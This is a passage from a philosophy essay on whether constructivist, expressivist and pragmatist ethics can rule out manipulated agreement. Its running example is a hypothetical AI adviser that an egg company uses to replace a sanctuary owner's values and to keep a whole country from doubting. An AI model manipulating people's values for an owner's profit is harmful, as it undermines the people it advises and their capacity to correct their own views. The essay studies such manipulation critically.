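Alexy's rules also require speakers to assert only what they believe, and Habermas held that anyone who makes an assertion implicitly claims to be sincere. An AI adviser may have no settled beliefs. It may argue for whichever side a user requests, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. If it believes nothing, it can neither be sincere nor lie.

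Unlike a library, the adviser answers objections and chooses its next sentence in light of the last reply. This is a reason against treating it as something that people just consult during their discussion, and so against requiring sincerity only of the people.

Or we could replace sincerity with something testable. Researchers might ask the adviser the same question a thousand times in different words, posing sometimes as farmers and sometimes as vegetarians. If it always puts the chance that hens in crowded sheds are in pain at about 0.7, it is at least not telling people what they want to hear. Listeners rely on sincerity partly to rule that out, so the test is a useful substitute. It works best for factual claims, where we can also check the adviser's answers against the evidence. If the adviser consistently told everyone that people may raise animals for food, it would only be pushing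 them all toward the same view.

Definitions that require a manipulator to have certain mental states can also wrongly exclude machines. On Breakey's definition, a rational manipulator believes her own conclusion, so an adviser without beliefs could do everything that Anna does and not count as a rational manipulator. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids this problem by starting from the person affected, whose behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. But "injustice" is a moral term, so a constructivist can't use this definition, for the same reason that she can't use "wrongful influence".

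Korsgaard's conditions of knowledge and power are easier to apply to machines, because we can check whether people know how the adviser orders its material, and whether they can make it reverse the order, without deciding what goes on inside it. Suppose the adviser explains its method and everyone asks to hear the case again in reverse order. If both groups now reach the same verdict, a constructivist has some reason to accept it. But the people who first heard about the herders may still say yes, while those who first heard about the slaughterhouse still say no. Both groups would then have known what was happening and had power over it, so Korsgaard's conditions would give us no reason to prefer either verdict.

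## If each person's values are the only standard, can manipulated values be ruled out?

When two fully informed groups reach opposite verdicts, this is less of a problem for Humeans than for Kantians, because Humeans never expected everyone to converge. If a person's reasons follow from her own values, the members of both groups may be right about what they themselves have reason to do. But then an adviser that changes people's values also changes their reasons, and it is unclear how a Humean could object.

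### MacIntyre's charge

The worry is older than Humean constructivism. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre raised it against emotivism, the view that moral judgements only express feelings or preferences. He said that if emotivism is true, there is no "genuine distinction" between manipulating people and dealing with them in other ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he reasoned that if no standard binds us both, I can't give you a reason to share my moral view, so I can only try to influence your feelings. Each of us then uses the other for our own ends, and even someone who dislikes living this way has to seek power, if only to avoid being used.

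MacIntyre had a real group in mind, the Bloomsbury admirers of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought people could intuit which things were good. One of them, John Maynard Keynes, later recalled that whoever seemed most certain won their discussions. In *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, Mahon (2013) repeats Keynes's memories of Moore's gasps of incredulity, Lytton Strachey's grim silences and Lowes Dickinson's shrugs. MacIntyre thought emotivism described quite accurately how such people used moral words, but not what the words meant.

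The gap between use and meaning makes his charge more serious. "That is bad" seems to appeal to a standard that holds for everyone, while "I disapprove of that, so you should too" does not. If emotivists are right, a speaker who says "that is bad" relies on an authority that doesn't exist. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, whom MacIntyre considered the most powerful defender of emotivism, came close to admitting this. In a 1937 article that Mahon quotes, he wrote that moral sentences, unlike orders, let us change people "in a much more subtle, less fully conscious way". On the hidden-influence view, much ordinary moral talk would then be manipulative. Emotivists could reply that moral words stop being misleading once everybody knows how they work. But MacIntyre thought emotivists should have recommended giving the words up, and he noticed that none did.

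### Stevenson on persuasion

Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who give different causes for an illness disagree in belief. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude, if neither is content to leave the other's preference alone. In *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson says that moral arguments usually involve both kinds of disagreement, but that attitudes predominate. He imagines a union and a company arguing over whether wages ought to rise. If the company points out that wages were much lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company comes to favour higher wages, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

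On Stevenson's account, a fact is relevant to a moral argument if it is likely to move somebody. Suppose an adviser tries out a thousand true statements about farming on test audiences and keeps the fifty that shift the most votes. By this standard, the test has shown that all fifty are relevant, so we couldn't accuse the adviser of distracting people with irrelevant facts. Most of us would add that a fact can move people more than it should. Stevenson could agree, but he would take "more than it should" to express our own attitude.

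Sometimes people agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is good. In Stevenson's example, a sympathetic man and a cold one agree about every consequence of paying a public dole, but only the sympathetic man thinks it would be good. Stevenson says no rational method can settle their disagreement. The sympathetic man might still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes "to see life through different eyes". Stevenson calls this persuasion, and sees no reason to neglect it just because it isn't rational.

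Stevenson can still tell persuasion from manipulation to some extent. He can point out that a lie about pigs works through a false belief, while a moving description of poverty may be accurate, and that influence may run both ways. MacIntyre complained that Stevenson's examples depict a world where "everyone is always trying to get at everyone else". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson thought that people who make moral claims mostly want mutual understanding, not "conquest". In his restaurant example, each friend is normally willing to revise his own preference.

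We could check whether the AI adviser meets this condition by seeing whether anything the hundred people say changes its recommendations. The check is useful, but an adviser that never changes its recommendations would fail it in both history A and history B. And a manipulator who doesn't care whether influence runs both ways can admit that it doesn't and keep manipulating. This may be what MacIntyre meant by the word "genuine".

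### Condemning manipulation from where one stands

Expressivists, who developed emotivism further, can simply reply to MacIntyre that they disapprove of manipulation. Their theory describes what people do when they make moral judgements and doesn't recommend any particular judgement. So it doesn't encourage manipulation, and someone who accepts it can hate manipulation as much as anyone else.

In a passage that Mahon quotes, the British emotivist A. J. Ayer considers an opponent whose moral "conditioning" was different from ours, and who still disagrees with us after accepting all the facts. Ayer thinks that calling this opponent's moral sense distorted means only that his values differ from ours. We feel that our values are better, but that is another value judgement, so we have no further argument to offer.

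Simon Blackburn thinks expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes, can say more. He calls his view quasi-realism because it aims to let them say most of what realists say. In *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, he explains how an expressivist can hold that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. She imagines a world in which everyone, herself included, approves, and judges that world by the sentiments she has now. When Blackburn tries to imagine himself valuing misery more than happiness, he finds the thought painful and regards the change as a deterioration.

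This works well for influences that haven't happened yet. We can imagine the drug in the water supply, see what it would do to people's opinions of factory farming, and condemn it. But people who have already drunk the water can likewise imagine never having drunk it, judge that life by the sentiments they have now, and be glad they drank it. Blackburn can consistently say that they are mistaken, because he thinks we always have to judge values from within some set of values. But the method wouldn't help an undecided listener choose between the two sides.

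*Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) raises a different objection. Most people who say that wrongness doesn't depend on our opinions think they are describing the nature of morality. Quasi-realists have to treat the remark as another moral opinion, and they can't plausibly explain why so many people would misunderstand their own words.

Constructivists can't simply adopt Blackburn's reply. He doesn't think anyone's attitudes make things right, so he can say that the people who drank the water are wrong.

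### Street's coherent eccentrics

According to *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000), MacIntyre thought his arguments also worked against other subjectivist theories, such as existentialism. Unlike emotivism, Sharon Street's Humean constructivism allows judgements about reasons to be true or false. A person can be wrong about her reasons, but only if she has the facts wrong or one of her judgements conflicts with the rest. Greif explains this with Street's example of two simple organisms, one of which values only its survival and the other only its death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to avoid it and the second has a reason to eat it, and neither is mistaken in what it values.

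Besides the coherent Caligula, Street's human examples include a man who cares most about counting blades of grass and another who cares most about clasping his hands. She uses them to argue against realists. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes a passage in which she compares a realist who is sure that we see the independent moral truth, while countless possible eccentrics miss it, to someone who insists without evidence that she has won the New York Lottery. The post replies that we needn't accept Street's odds. On Street's own view, each person's values set the standard for that person, so nobody needs this kind of luck. But it also follows that nobody can have the wrong values overall, even if somebody else chose them.

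### Helen and the hens

Suppose Helen runs a sanctuary for hens that egg farms no longer want. She values kindness to animals, her friendships with the volunteers, and making up her own mind. Every evening for two years, she talks to an adviser owned by an egg company. It never tells her anything false, but it dwells on how tiresome the volunteers are, how little money she has, and how satisfying it is to run something large. Then she sells the sanctuary and opens a shed for 20,000 hens. She knows exactly how they live, and it doesn't bother her. She has read the company's records of how it planned the change, and she is grateful.

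Suppose the replacement is complete, so that nothing Helen still values counts against the shed. A great deal has gone wrong, but only by the values she used to hold. On Street's view, her old values gave her conclusive reason not to open the shed, and her new ones give her conclusive reason to keep it open.

Greif argues that, on this view, people can't correctly judge a past or future self whose values barely overlap with their own. He imagines Alex, who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it, although he has learned no new facts about the people he hated. On this view, if nothing Alex valued at the time counted decisively against joining, he had no conclusive reason to stay out, so his regret is a mistake. Greif thinks people likewise can't correctly judge whether to become someone very different.

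Greif's point about regret is a serious problem for Street, but his point about the future seems too strong. The old Helen cares about hens, including those that will be alive in two years' time, so she has an excellent reason to switch the adviser off. Street makes a related point about a man who doesn't mind what happens to him on future Tuesdays. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports, if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, and the earlier ones try to schedule agony for Tuesday. Likewise, on Street's theory the old Helen has reason to prevent the change and the new Helen has reason to protect it, but the theory doesn't settle which of them should prevail.

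### Which Helen should decide?

Giving priority to the old Helen because she was there first would imply that Alex should have stayed in the Klan, since his conversion was a disaster by his earlier values. It would also rule out much of education. MacIntyre describes teaching chess to a child who cares only about candy. The teacher offers her some for playing and more for winning, so at first she has every reason to cheat. Later she comes to enjoy the skills that chess requires, and cheating would spoil what she now plays for, though her original values gave her no reason to become that kind of player.

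It is also unclear how far back to go. Suppose that Helen's former volunteers hire a second adviser, which restores her old values by the same methods. If we judge by the values she had just before the latest change, they have wronged her, but if we judge by the values she had before the first one, they have rescued her. We could go back to the last values that nobody had manipulated, but we would first need to know what manipulation is. (Christman's historical test ran into similar trouble.)

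Perhaps we should ignore how people came to hold their values. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if we discovered that a hypnotist had caused one of our moral beliefs, we could not justifiably assume that it was true. Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that we can never just assume that a moral belief is true, whatever caused it. We should look for a good justification, and whether there is one doesn't depend on how we came to hold the belief. This advice works for a realist, who can ignore Helen's adviser and ask whether it is all right to crowd hens into sheds. A Humean who asks what Helen has reason to do can consult only her current values, which support using the sheds.

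Helen's values about how she wants to change seem to help more. She valued making up her own mind, which presumably meant changing through argument and experience, without anyone steering her for profit. Alex may have wanted to learn from the people he met. If so, we can approve of his conversion and condemn Helen's by their own standards, without an outside moral premise. For most real people, this is probably the best answer a Humean has.

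But the adviser can change these values too, and if it changes them first, Helen may approve of everything that follows. She could try to prevent this by entrenching one value, as a constitution entrenches a clause. It might be a rule never to let anyone with something to sell change how she decides what to care about. The adviser's first step would then violate her values. But once the adviser had removed the rule along with her other values, the new Helen would have no reason to restore it. A Humean who says that the rule still binds her is again giving priority to the old Helen. Some people would also entrench the wrong things, as Alex might have done by swearing never to let a friendship weaken his loyalty to the Klan.

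Helen's old friends could instead judge her by their own values and say the adviser has made her callous. Expressivists recommend this approach, which would also justify Alex's regret, because he could condemn his past by the standards he has now. Street rejects this approach and holds that Helen's standpoint determines whether Helen has a reason to close the shed. So if the friends say she has a reason and the company says she doesn't, one side is wrong. If the truth depended on the speaker's values, both could be right and they wouldn't really be disagreeing.

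Streumer's *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (2025) argues that reductive realists, who often face a similar charge of relativism, can answer it by copying the moves expressivists make. Constructivists might try this too. The friends could then say, by their own standards, that the company is simply mistaken. But the company could say the same about the friends, so if Helen were one of the hundred people, whether her vote counted would depend on whose standards were applied.

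Street could also accept the result, as she does with Caligula, and say that the new Helen has every reason to run her shed. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it doesn't oblige anyone to let her. Her friends still have their own reasons to campaign against the shed, sue the company, and bring the old Helen back if they can.

Even so, Helen's case is harder to accept than Caligula's. Nobody arranged for Caligula to have his values, but the egg company wanted Helen to have a reason to open a shed, and gave her one by removing the values that stood in the way. Greif describes how mistakes can produce reasons on Street's view. Someone wrongly rejects one of her correct judgements, then later wrongly drops another and adopts a new one. Different reasons now follow from her values, and she really has those reasons, although she wouldn't have them if she had thought clearly. Greif's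 thinker makes her mistakes unaided, but an adviser could choose them for her. The adviser would need to mislead her only during the change, because once her new values were settled and coherent, she would no longer be making any mistake.

### Why thoroughness helps the manipulator

Now suppose that the company had stopped after six months. Helen wants to open the shed, but she can't bear to see a dog in a crate, and she misses her friends. Street's theory now gives us grounds to criticise her. Street discusses a smoker with important plans for his seventies, who gives his health too little weight by the standards of his other values. Helen similarly gives too little weight to the hens. A friend can ask her why a dog's misery matters and a hen's doesn't, and she will find the question hard to answer.

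Suppose Helen starts with ten equally strong values that all count against opening the shed, and each value the adviser replaces then counts in favour of it. After four replacements, she still has six values against opening it and four in favour, so she would be making a mistake if she opened it. After six replacements she would not, and after ten she wouldn't even feel torn. An adviser that replaces four values therefore leads Helen into a mistake and one that replaces all ten doesn't, although most of us would think the second had done something worse.

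Real people hold some values more strongly than others, which makes manipulation easier. Street tells people to reason from their strongest values, so an adviser might need to change only Helen's strongest one. She would then discard the others herself as she tried to make her values consistent.

A leftover value doesn't always prove that someone has made a mistake, either. In Greif's version of the smoking example, the man thinks about his future plans, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be underestimating how much he values his health, or he may have stopped valuing it, and Greif knows of nothing in Street's theory that distinguishes the two. If Helen says the same about the dog, we can't tell whether she is making a mistake or has lost the last of her old values.

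Humeans can reasonably reply that a person's values are rarely replaced completely. Most manipulation probably leaves some trace of the old ones, such as an old friendship or a pang when a lorry full of hens goes past. Their theory may then give sensible answers about nearly everyone who has actually been manipulated, but it would do so less often as advisers became more thorough.

### When nobody is left to object

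Suppose the company does to a whole country what it did to Helen. At the start, 60% of people have values that permit crowded sheds and 40% have values that forbid them, so for a Humean no single answer holds for everyone. Afterwards everyone's values permit the sheds, so one answer does. Critics often complain that Humean constructivism can't guarantee moral agreement, but in this country the company has produced it.

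If the company misses a few people, they can still object, just as Helen could on the basis of her leftover values. But those values gave Helen herself a reason to close the shed, whereas on a Humean view the dissenters' values give reasons only to the dissenters. The rest of the country can correctly say that it has no reason to listen, unless its own values give it one.

Blackburn asks what Street can say about a world in which we all enjoy cruelty to animals. If she has to say that it is as good as ours, he writes, "then heaven help us". Street could answer that it is worse by our values, and that we have reason to prevent it now, as the old Helen had reason to switch off the adviser. But if the people in that world had coherent values, she couldn't say they were making a mistake. Blackburn also points out that Street lets people correct some of their values by appealing to their other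 values, so she must accept that something can be wrong even when everyone thinks otherwise. He is right, but people in this country can't correct their values that way, because no conflicting values remain.

A Humean might appeal to the past. Jocelyn Maclure defends a Humean constructivism that gives a role to values people have come to share over history. Even after everyone in the country had stopped caring about animals, its old laws and novels would show that people once did, and a later generation might notice. This would give that generation a reason to change back only if values that nobody holds any longer still count. A Humean who says they do lets earlier people's values overrule those of the living, as in the proposal to let the old Helen decide.

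MacIntyre instead looks for standards in shared practices such as chess. A player can't become a grandmaster by announcing that he is one, because other players set the standard, and he has to learn from them before he can help to change it. This gives some protection against an adviser that flatters one player. But the chess community can change the rules, and MacIntyre thinks every morality likewise belongs to a particular society. An adviser that coached every player could change what they all regarded as good chess, and they might see the change as progress. MacIntyre says that people in a healthy tradition keep arguing about what it means and how to improve it. That would help only if the players could still reach conclusions the adviser didn't want.

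## How do pragmatists separate inquiry from imposed consensus?

Pragmatists don't let a community's present opinion settle what is true, even if everyone shares it. Misak's *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000) defines a true belief as one that experience and argument would not defeat. Suppose everyone in the country that the egg company changed now accepts crowded sheds. If more experience and argument would change their minds, then on this definition their acceptance doesn't make the sheds permissible, even if they never encounter that experience or argument.

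Misak's definition separates what people accept from what is right without assuming moral facts independent of what people think. Most people in many countries once accepted slavery. If present acceptance made things right, slavery would have been permissible then and become wrong when opinion shifted. Under Misak's definition, the first abolitionists could be right before they had convinced anyone.

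But "further argument and experience" can't include everything that might later change people's minds. A skilful adviser could move a group from 90 saying yes to 90 saying no, and back again a month later. If every such change counts as a defeat, no disputed moral claim is true, because none would survive them all. Pragmatists therefore have to say which influences count as inquiry.

### Peirce's four methods

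In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Peirce, the American scientist and philosopher who founded pragmatism, compares four ways of settling opinion. He starts from doubt, an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry and says that its only aim is to settle opinion. He says a firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true, even though we may imagine that we want truth as well. If he is right, it seems that any method will do if it leaves people with settled beliefs.

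The simplest method is tenacity, which means repeating what you already think and avoiding whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce admits that tenacity can make people happy. If a man can keep every contrary consideration out of view all his life, Peirce doesn't see "what can be said against his doing so". Most people can't, because they meet others who think differently and it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

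Under the method of authority, a state or church fixes everyone's beliefs. It teaches the approved doctrine to the young, keeps people ignorant of reasons to doubt it, and terrifies or kills those who object. Peirce thinks this works far better than tenacity, and some of the resulting creeds have lasted for ages, changing too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. It fails, he argues, because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people keep thinking about the unregulated subjects and learn that people in other countries and centuries have held very different beliefs. They realise that they would have held those beliefs too if they had grown up in those places and times, and they begin to doubt their own.

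In the a priori method, people talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Peirce finds this more respectable, but says it makes inquiry resemble taste, which follows fashion. In one of his examples, a man whose government has left him entirely free consults his conscience and concludes that polygamy is licentious. Then he learns that many Hindus reject Christianity because they think Christians treat women immorally, and he has to admit that accidents shaped his conscience as well.

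Peirce argues that only the method of science lets something our thinking can't affect determine what we believe. On his view, there are real things, and anyone who investigates them for long enough will reach the same conclusion. Science is also the only one of the four methods he considers that people can follow wrongly. When a state suppresses heresy, the only test of whether it is doing so properly is what the state thinks, so it "cannot pursue the method wrongly". A scientist can follow her rules faithfully and still discover, by investigating, that they were bad.

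Imposed agreement gives people no way to discover that their standard is a bad one, which seems a better objection to it than instability. The same objection applies to any self-certifying agreement. But constructivists can't simply adopt the method of science for ethics, because Peirce's explanation of that method relies on real things that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Without such things, people are left consulting their consciences, which he thinks is not very different from obeying authority.

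### What a believer owes to other people

Misak tries to show that moral inquiry is more than a matter of taste, starting from what it is to believe something. As *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* describes her view, which draws on Peirce, truth is a constitutive norm of belief, meaning that aiming at truth is part of believing. Anyone who aims at truth is also concerned with reasons and argument, so someone who sincerely believes that people may keep hens in crowded sheds is committed to defending this with reasons, and to giving it up if reasons and experience count against it. Other people have arguments and experiences that he lacks, so he has to listen to them. A director of the egg company who threatens former workers into silence therefore breaks a commitment he took on just by holding a belief.

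For this to work in ethics, "experience" has to include more than what instruments record. Opinions about sheds must be tested against a worker's horror on first entering one, much as a theory in physics is tested against an unexpected measurement. This is reasonable, but a skilled adviser can produce either horror or the calm of a worker who feels nothing, so someone still has to decide which of them is evidence.

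Other philosophers deny that truth is a constitutive norm of belief, so *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* looks for weaker premises that they could accept. Even if Misak is right about belief, her argument binds only those who take part as believers, a limit it shares with Habermas's rules of argument. An adviser with no beliefs has therefore made no commitment. In history A, the hundred people keep the commitment they have made by considering every argument and experience they meet, but the adviser chooses the order in which they meet them.

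### Who takes part in Kitcher's conversation?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asks for more than willingness to listen. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks societies make progress when they change their moral practices to overcome "the problems that beset them". His main examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks these changes were slower and less steady than they had to be, though the last was fairly quick, and that a better method would have helped.

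Kitcher calls his method "democratic contractualism". People faced with a moral problem should try to approximate an ideal conversation that includes everyone's perspective. The participants rely on accurate information and care about one another enough to seek an outcome they can all live with.

The demand for accurate information is the least moral of these conditions, and it excludes history C, as Rawls's condition of true information did.

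Including everyone requires deciding who counts as "everyone". If it means every person affected, a conversation about Helen's shed includes Helen, her workers and her customers. If it means every creature with something at stake, the conversation has 20,000 more participants, and whoever speaks for them will presumably object to the shed. Deciding who takes part is therefore a large part of deciding whether the shed is permissible, so the requirement to include everyone is not purely procedural.

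Mutual concern is a moral condition, so it brings back Wright's problem with "morally suitable" judges. It may also conflict with inclusion. In *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, Lalumera (2025) raises this tension between including people and requiring them to be virtuous. Slave owners had a perspective on slavery, but many had no concern for the people they enslaved. Kitcher has to leave those owners out of the conversation or imagine them as better people than they were.

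Kitcher might say that history taught us these conditions. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes how we could learn what a good procedure looks like by studying the methods behind clear historical cases of moral progress. For example, abolition came partly because some people listened to enslaved people when slave owners did not, which is some reason to think that inclusion helps. The paper also considers the more ambitious idea that using a good method could *constitute* progress and not just lead to it.

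However, people use the values they already have to choose the clear cases. In the country that the egg company changed, historians might count the end of squeamishness about hens among the great advances and recommend the company's methods to other reformers. Kitcher could reply that hens in a crowded shed have a problem whatever historians write. They do, but whether a society has to overcome that problem again depends on whose problems count.

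### Rorty on persuasion and force

In *What is pragmatism* (online since 2024), a conversation with James Conant and Hilary Putnam, Richard Rorty says you wouldn't need to worry about whether a belief corresponded to reality if you could justify it to everyone, past, present and future, in ideally free discussion with as much evidence as possible. Rorty, the best-known pragmatist of the late twentieth century, didn't try to list the conditions of good inquiry.

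Rorty goes further in his 1986 London Review of Books essay, *The Contingency of Community*, where he says that a liberal society is content to call "true" whatever comes out of free and open encounters. John Milton had written that truth always wins such encounters. Rorty rejects this as a defence of free speech because it suggests that we have independent criteria for whether truth is present and whether an encounter is free, and he thinks we have neither.

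Much then depends on what "free" means. Rorty says a liberal society allows anything done by words rather than deeds and by persuasion rather than force, though he admits that no very neat line separates persuasion from force. In his account, we start from obvious cases of each, such as Socratic dialogue and hypnotic suggestion, and then try to deal with messier ones like brainwashing, media hype and what Marxists call false consciousness. He calls the resulting distinction "no fuzzier than most".

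Judges often work this way, comparing a new case with old ones without exact definitions. But a persuasive adviser resembles both of Rorty's obvious cases. It answers questions and gives reasons, as Socrates did, but like a hypnotist it may know where its listener will end up and why, when she doesn't. People who reflected under *S*<sub>1</sub> will group it with Socrates, and people who reflected under *S*<sub>2</sub> will place it closer to the hypnotist. A court could settle the matter for practical purposes, but the need to decide is a poor reason to let the court's decision determine which agreements make acts right.

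Rorty also limits the distinction between rational and irrational persuasion to arguments within a shared vocabulary. When a new way of talking replaces an old one, its opponents dismiss it as fashion or decadence, its supporters dismiss their objections as prejudice, and no neutral criteria can settle who is right. Rorty doesn't want to describe Christianity or the Enlightenment as a lucky fall into irrationality, so he concludes that "rational" is a poor word for judging changes this large.

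That leaves Rorty little to say about an adviser that changes people's vocabulary. Suppose Helen's adviser taught her to talk about "units" and "throughput" instead of hens and suffering. Her old friends think she has been corrupted, while Helen thinks she has grown up. On Rorty's account, we should expect both reactions whether the new vocabulary is an advance or a disaster.

Misak has complained that Rorty would have "nothing to say" to Nazis, according to *Richard Rorty and the Demands of Liberalism* (2022). He could raise many objections, starting with the people they murdered, but he can't say that something beyond all human practices condemns them.

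### O'Brien listens to Winston

In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith lives under a Party that rewrites every record to fit whatever it now says. O'Brien, a senior Party member, tortures Winston until he believes that two and two make five. O'Brien wants more than obedience, and he tells Winston that when he finally surrenders, "it must be of your own free will".

In *Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth*, Conant uses O'Brien's conversation with Winston in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* against Rorty. Putnam had asked Rorty whether a statement can be warranted when most of the speaker's peers say it isn't. Rorty replied by imagining a woman whose community, apart from one or two dubious characters, thinks she must be a bit crazy. They have listened patiently to her defence and made sustained attempts to talk her out of what she says. Rorty couldn't see how she might still be warranted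 unless there were some standard outside all human points of view. Conant answers that O'Brien also listens patiently to Winston and makes sustained attempts to talk him out of his claims.

One of those claims is about aeroplanes. Winston remembers them from before the Party existed, but the Party says that it invented them, its claim is in the history books, and nobody Winston knows would dare to take his side. Conant thinks Winston's belief is still warranted, and he doesn't appeal to a standard outside all human points of view. People in Winston's society still use "invent" as we do, so that nobody can invent something that already exists. Winston is therefore following his community's own norms, which the rest of the community is breaking.

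Conant calls a situation like Winston's a "totalitarian scenario", which has three features:

- People's beliefs answer only to whatever produces consensus in their community.
- The consensus bears no relation to the facts, not even the relation that an ordinary lie bears to them.
- The community systematically puts any other standard out of reach.

Orwell had seen something close to this during the Spanish Civil War, when he read newspaper reports of great battles in places where there had been no fighting.

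Rorty can easily say that Winston's encounter with O'Brien was not free, because torture is force. The contented Party member is a harder case. As Conant points out, the Party has no laws, and a well-adjusted member can say whatever he likes without getting hurt, because he never wants to say anything the Party minds. Rorty wrote that what matters is being able to say what you believe without getting hurt, and that if we take care of freedom, "truth can take care of itself". By that measure the contented member is free. Rorty could say that the fear behind the man's adjustment is also a kind of force, but that would not cover the egg company, whose customers are just as well adjusted even though it frightens nobody.

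In his published response to Conant, Rorty grants that in a totalitarian society agreement is no longer "a good sign of truth". But he denies that Winston can turn to the facts instead, because there is no such procedure. Winston is like someone with delusions, who may never know whether he is crazy or everyone around him is lying. This seems right about what Winston can find out. Conant's point was about whether Winston's belief is warranted, and it could be warranted even if he had no way to convince anyone. (Rorty has defenders. *Revisiting truth and freedom in Orwell and Rorty* finds no positive connection between realist truth and political liberalism, and at least a minimal connection between Rorty's own account of truth and support for liberal democracy.)

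Constructivists can't use Rorty's response in ethics, because they think agreement makes things right rather than being a sign of moral truth. If the Party had persuaded everyone that cruelty was fine, constructivists would have to say that this kind of agreement doesn't make anything right, and then say which kind does.

Conant's standard is also weaker in ethics than for aeroplanes. He argues that the Party's demands are incoherent, because members have to keep the ordinary norms for using words and also override them whenever the Party wishes, without noticing. A critic can therefore always find a norm that the Party is breaking. The egg company doesn't demand this of its customers, who know how the hens live, use the word "pain" correctly, and don't mind. As with Helen, a critic can accuse them of inconsistency only if they still hold some of their old values.

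### A consensus that nobody challenges

Peirce expected authority to fail because it leaves gaps. Orwell was less confident. In a passage Conant quotes, he says the Inquisition failed, but that it lacked the resources of a modern state, such as radio, press censorship, standardised education and secret police. An AI adviser could leave even fewer gaps, because it can discuss every subject with every person and answer a doubt the same day it arises.

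It doesn't even have to prevent doubt, as long as it stops doubt from spreading. Suppose that in a country of ten million, ten people a year begin, without any prompting, to doubt that crowded sheds are acceptable. If each doubter convinces 1.5 other people on average, and each of those convinces 1.5 more, a single doubter leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round alone, and the number keeps growing. Now suppose that the adviser gets to the doubters' friends first, and the average falls to 0.5. The expected total from each original doubter, counting that person, is:

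> 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Ten spontaneous doubters a year then lead to about twenty doubters in total, and most people will never meet one. Peirce's argument works only if the average stays above 1, and he gives no reason why a determined influencer couldn't push it below 1.

Foreigners might do what the doubters at home can't, unless they use the same adviser. The change could also be too gradual for anyone to notice. If 40% of people object to the sheds and the adviser reduces this by one percentage point a year, nobody objects after forty years, yet each year looks much like the one before. The country's old novels may still reflect the earlier attitudes, but readers puzzled by them could ask the adviser to explain them.

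A consensus that is never challenged passes the test of stability. Peirce concedes earlier in his essay that he can say nothing against a man who succeeds in keeping contrary thoughts away for life. At the end, he gives another reason for preferring science: people want their opinions to coincide with the facts, and there is no reason the other methods should achieve this. This reason is more convincing, because how long an opinion lasts has little to do with whether it is correct. For example, a tolerant society might lose its tolerance after ten years of effective propaganda. But constructivists can't give Peirce's second reason in ethics.

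Misak's definition handles the silent country better, because it depends on what *would* defeat a belief. The consensus about hens is false if argument and experience would overturn it, even if the adviser never lets this happen. So we should imagine the adviser switched off and the people hearing every objection. But if these are the people as they are now, after forty years with the adviser, they may hear every objection and remain unmoved. If they are the people as they would have been without it, we have to explain why the teachers and advertisers who would have shaped them instead are any better. Perhaps the starting point would stop mattering if inquiry went on long enough, but nobody knows whether it would.

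### Revising the rules while using them

Pragmatists can fairly object that this requires a starting point free of all influence, which nobody has in any subject. Inquirers start with the standards they have and correct them one at a time, relying on the others while they do. Conant notes that we sometimes discover that our rules of inquiry don't improve our chances of being right, and then change them. For example, doctors used to judge a treatment by whether their patients got better. Then they learned, by watching patients, that many also get better on sugar pills, so they began to compare new drugs with sugar pills. They used observation to correct the way they observed, which is circular but improved medicine.

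The hundred people could do something similar. *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> disagree about order and emphasis, but people under either standard may think lies and hypnosis spoil a verdict. They may also think someone who changes her mind should be able to say what changed it. Suppose a woman who reflected under *S*<sub>1</sub> hears the same material in another order. Her opinion reverses, and she can't name anything she has learned. By a standard she already holds, something is wrong with the way the adviser taught her. The toy model made the two standards look isolated from each other because it left out people's other beliefs. This reply is good and may be enough for most disagreements among real people.

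The circle in medicine was harmless because whether a patient died didn't depend on what her doctor thought of his methods, so observation could count against a method that every doctor liked. Ethics has fewer independent checks of this kind, so it relies more on other people to catch mistakes. They can do this only if the adviser hasn't shaped them too. Three friends who check one another's reasoning provide something like three checks if they formed their views separately, but little more than one if they have all spent the year with the same adviser.

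So people can safely revise their standards from within as long as the influence they are examining doesn't also control the examination. An auditor could check this without having any opinion about hens, by finding out whether people meet critics whom the adviser hasn't coached and whether those critics ever change anyone's mind about the adviser's methods. Her test wouldn't distinguish history A from history B on its own, but it would show whether the people in either history could still correct themselves.

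Misak can explain why critics must be independent. On her definition, today's agreement is only evidence of what would survive further inquiry, and a test that couldn't have failed provides no evidence. Constructivists who think today's agreement makes acts right can't give this explanation. Even for Misak, the demand for independent critics is a non-procedural standard. The hundred people may question it, but they have to follow it while they do so.

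Revision also requires someone to sense that something is wrong and to have words for it. Conant quotes the appendix to Orwell's novel, where the best translation of a famous passage from the Declaration of Independence into the Party's new language is the single word *crimethink*. People can invent new words, and Rorty thinks that moral progress depends on it, but first they have to feel that the old ones leave something out. According to Conant, the Party has to put enormous effort into falsifying evidence to keep people from feeling a need for better rules of inquiry. The egg company would have much less to do, because its customers already have the facts about hens right.

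## What can experiments on AI persuasion show about which agreements count?

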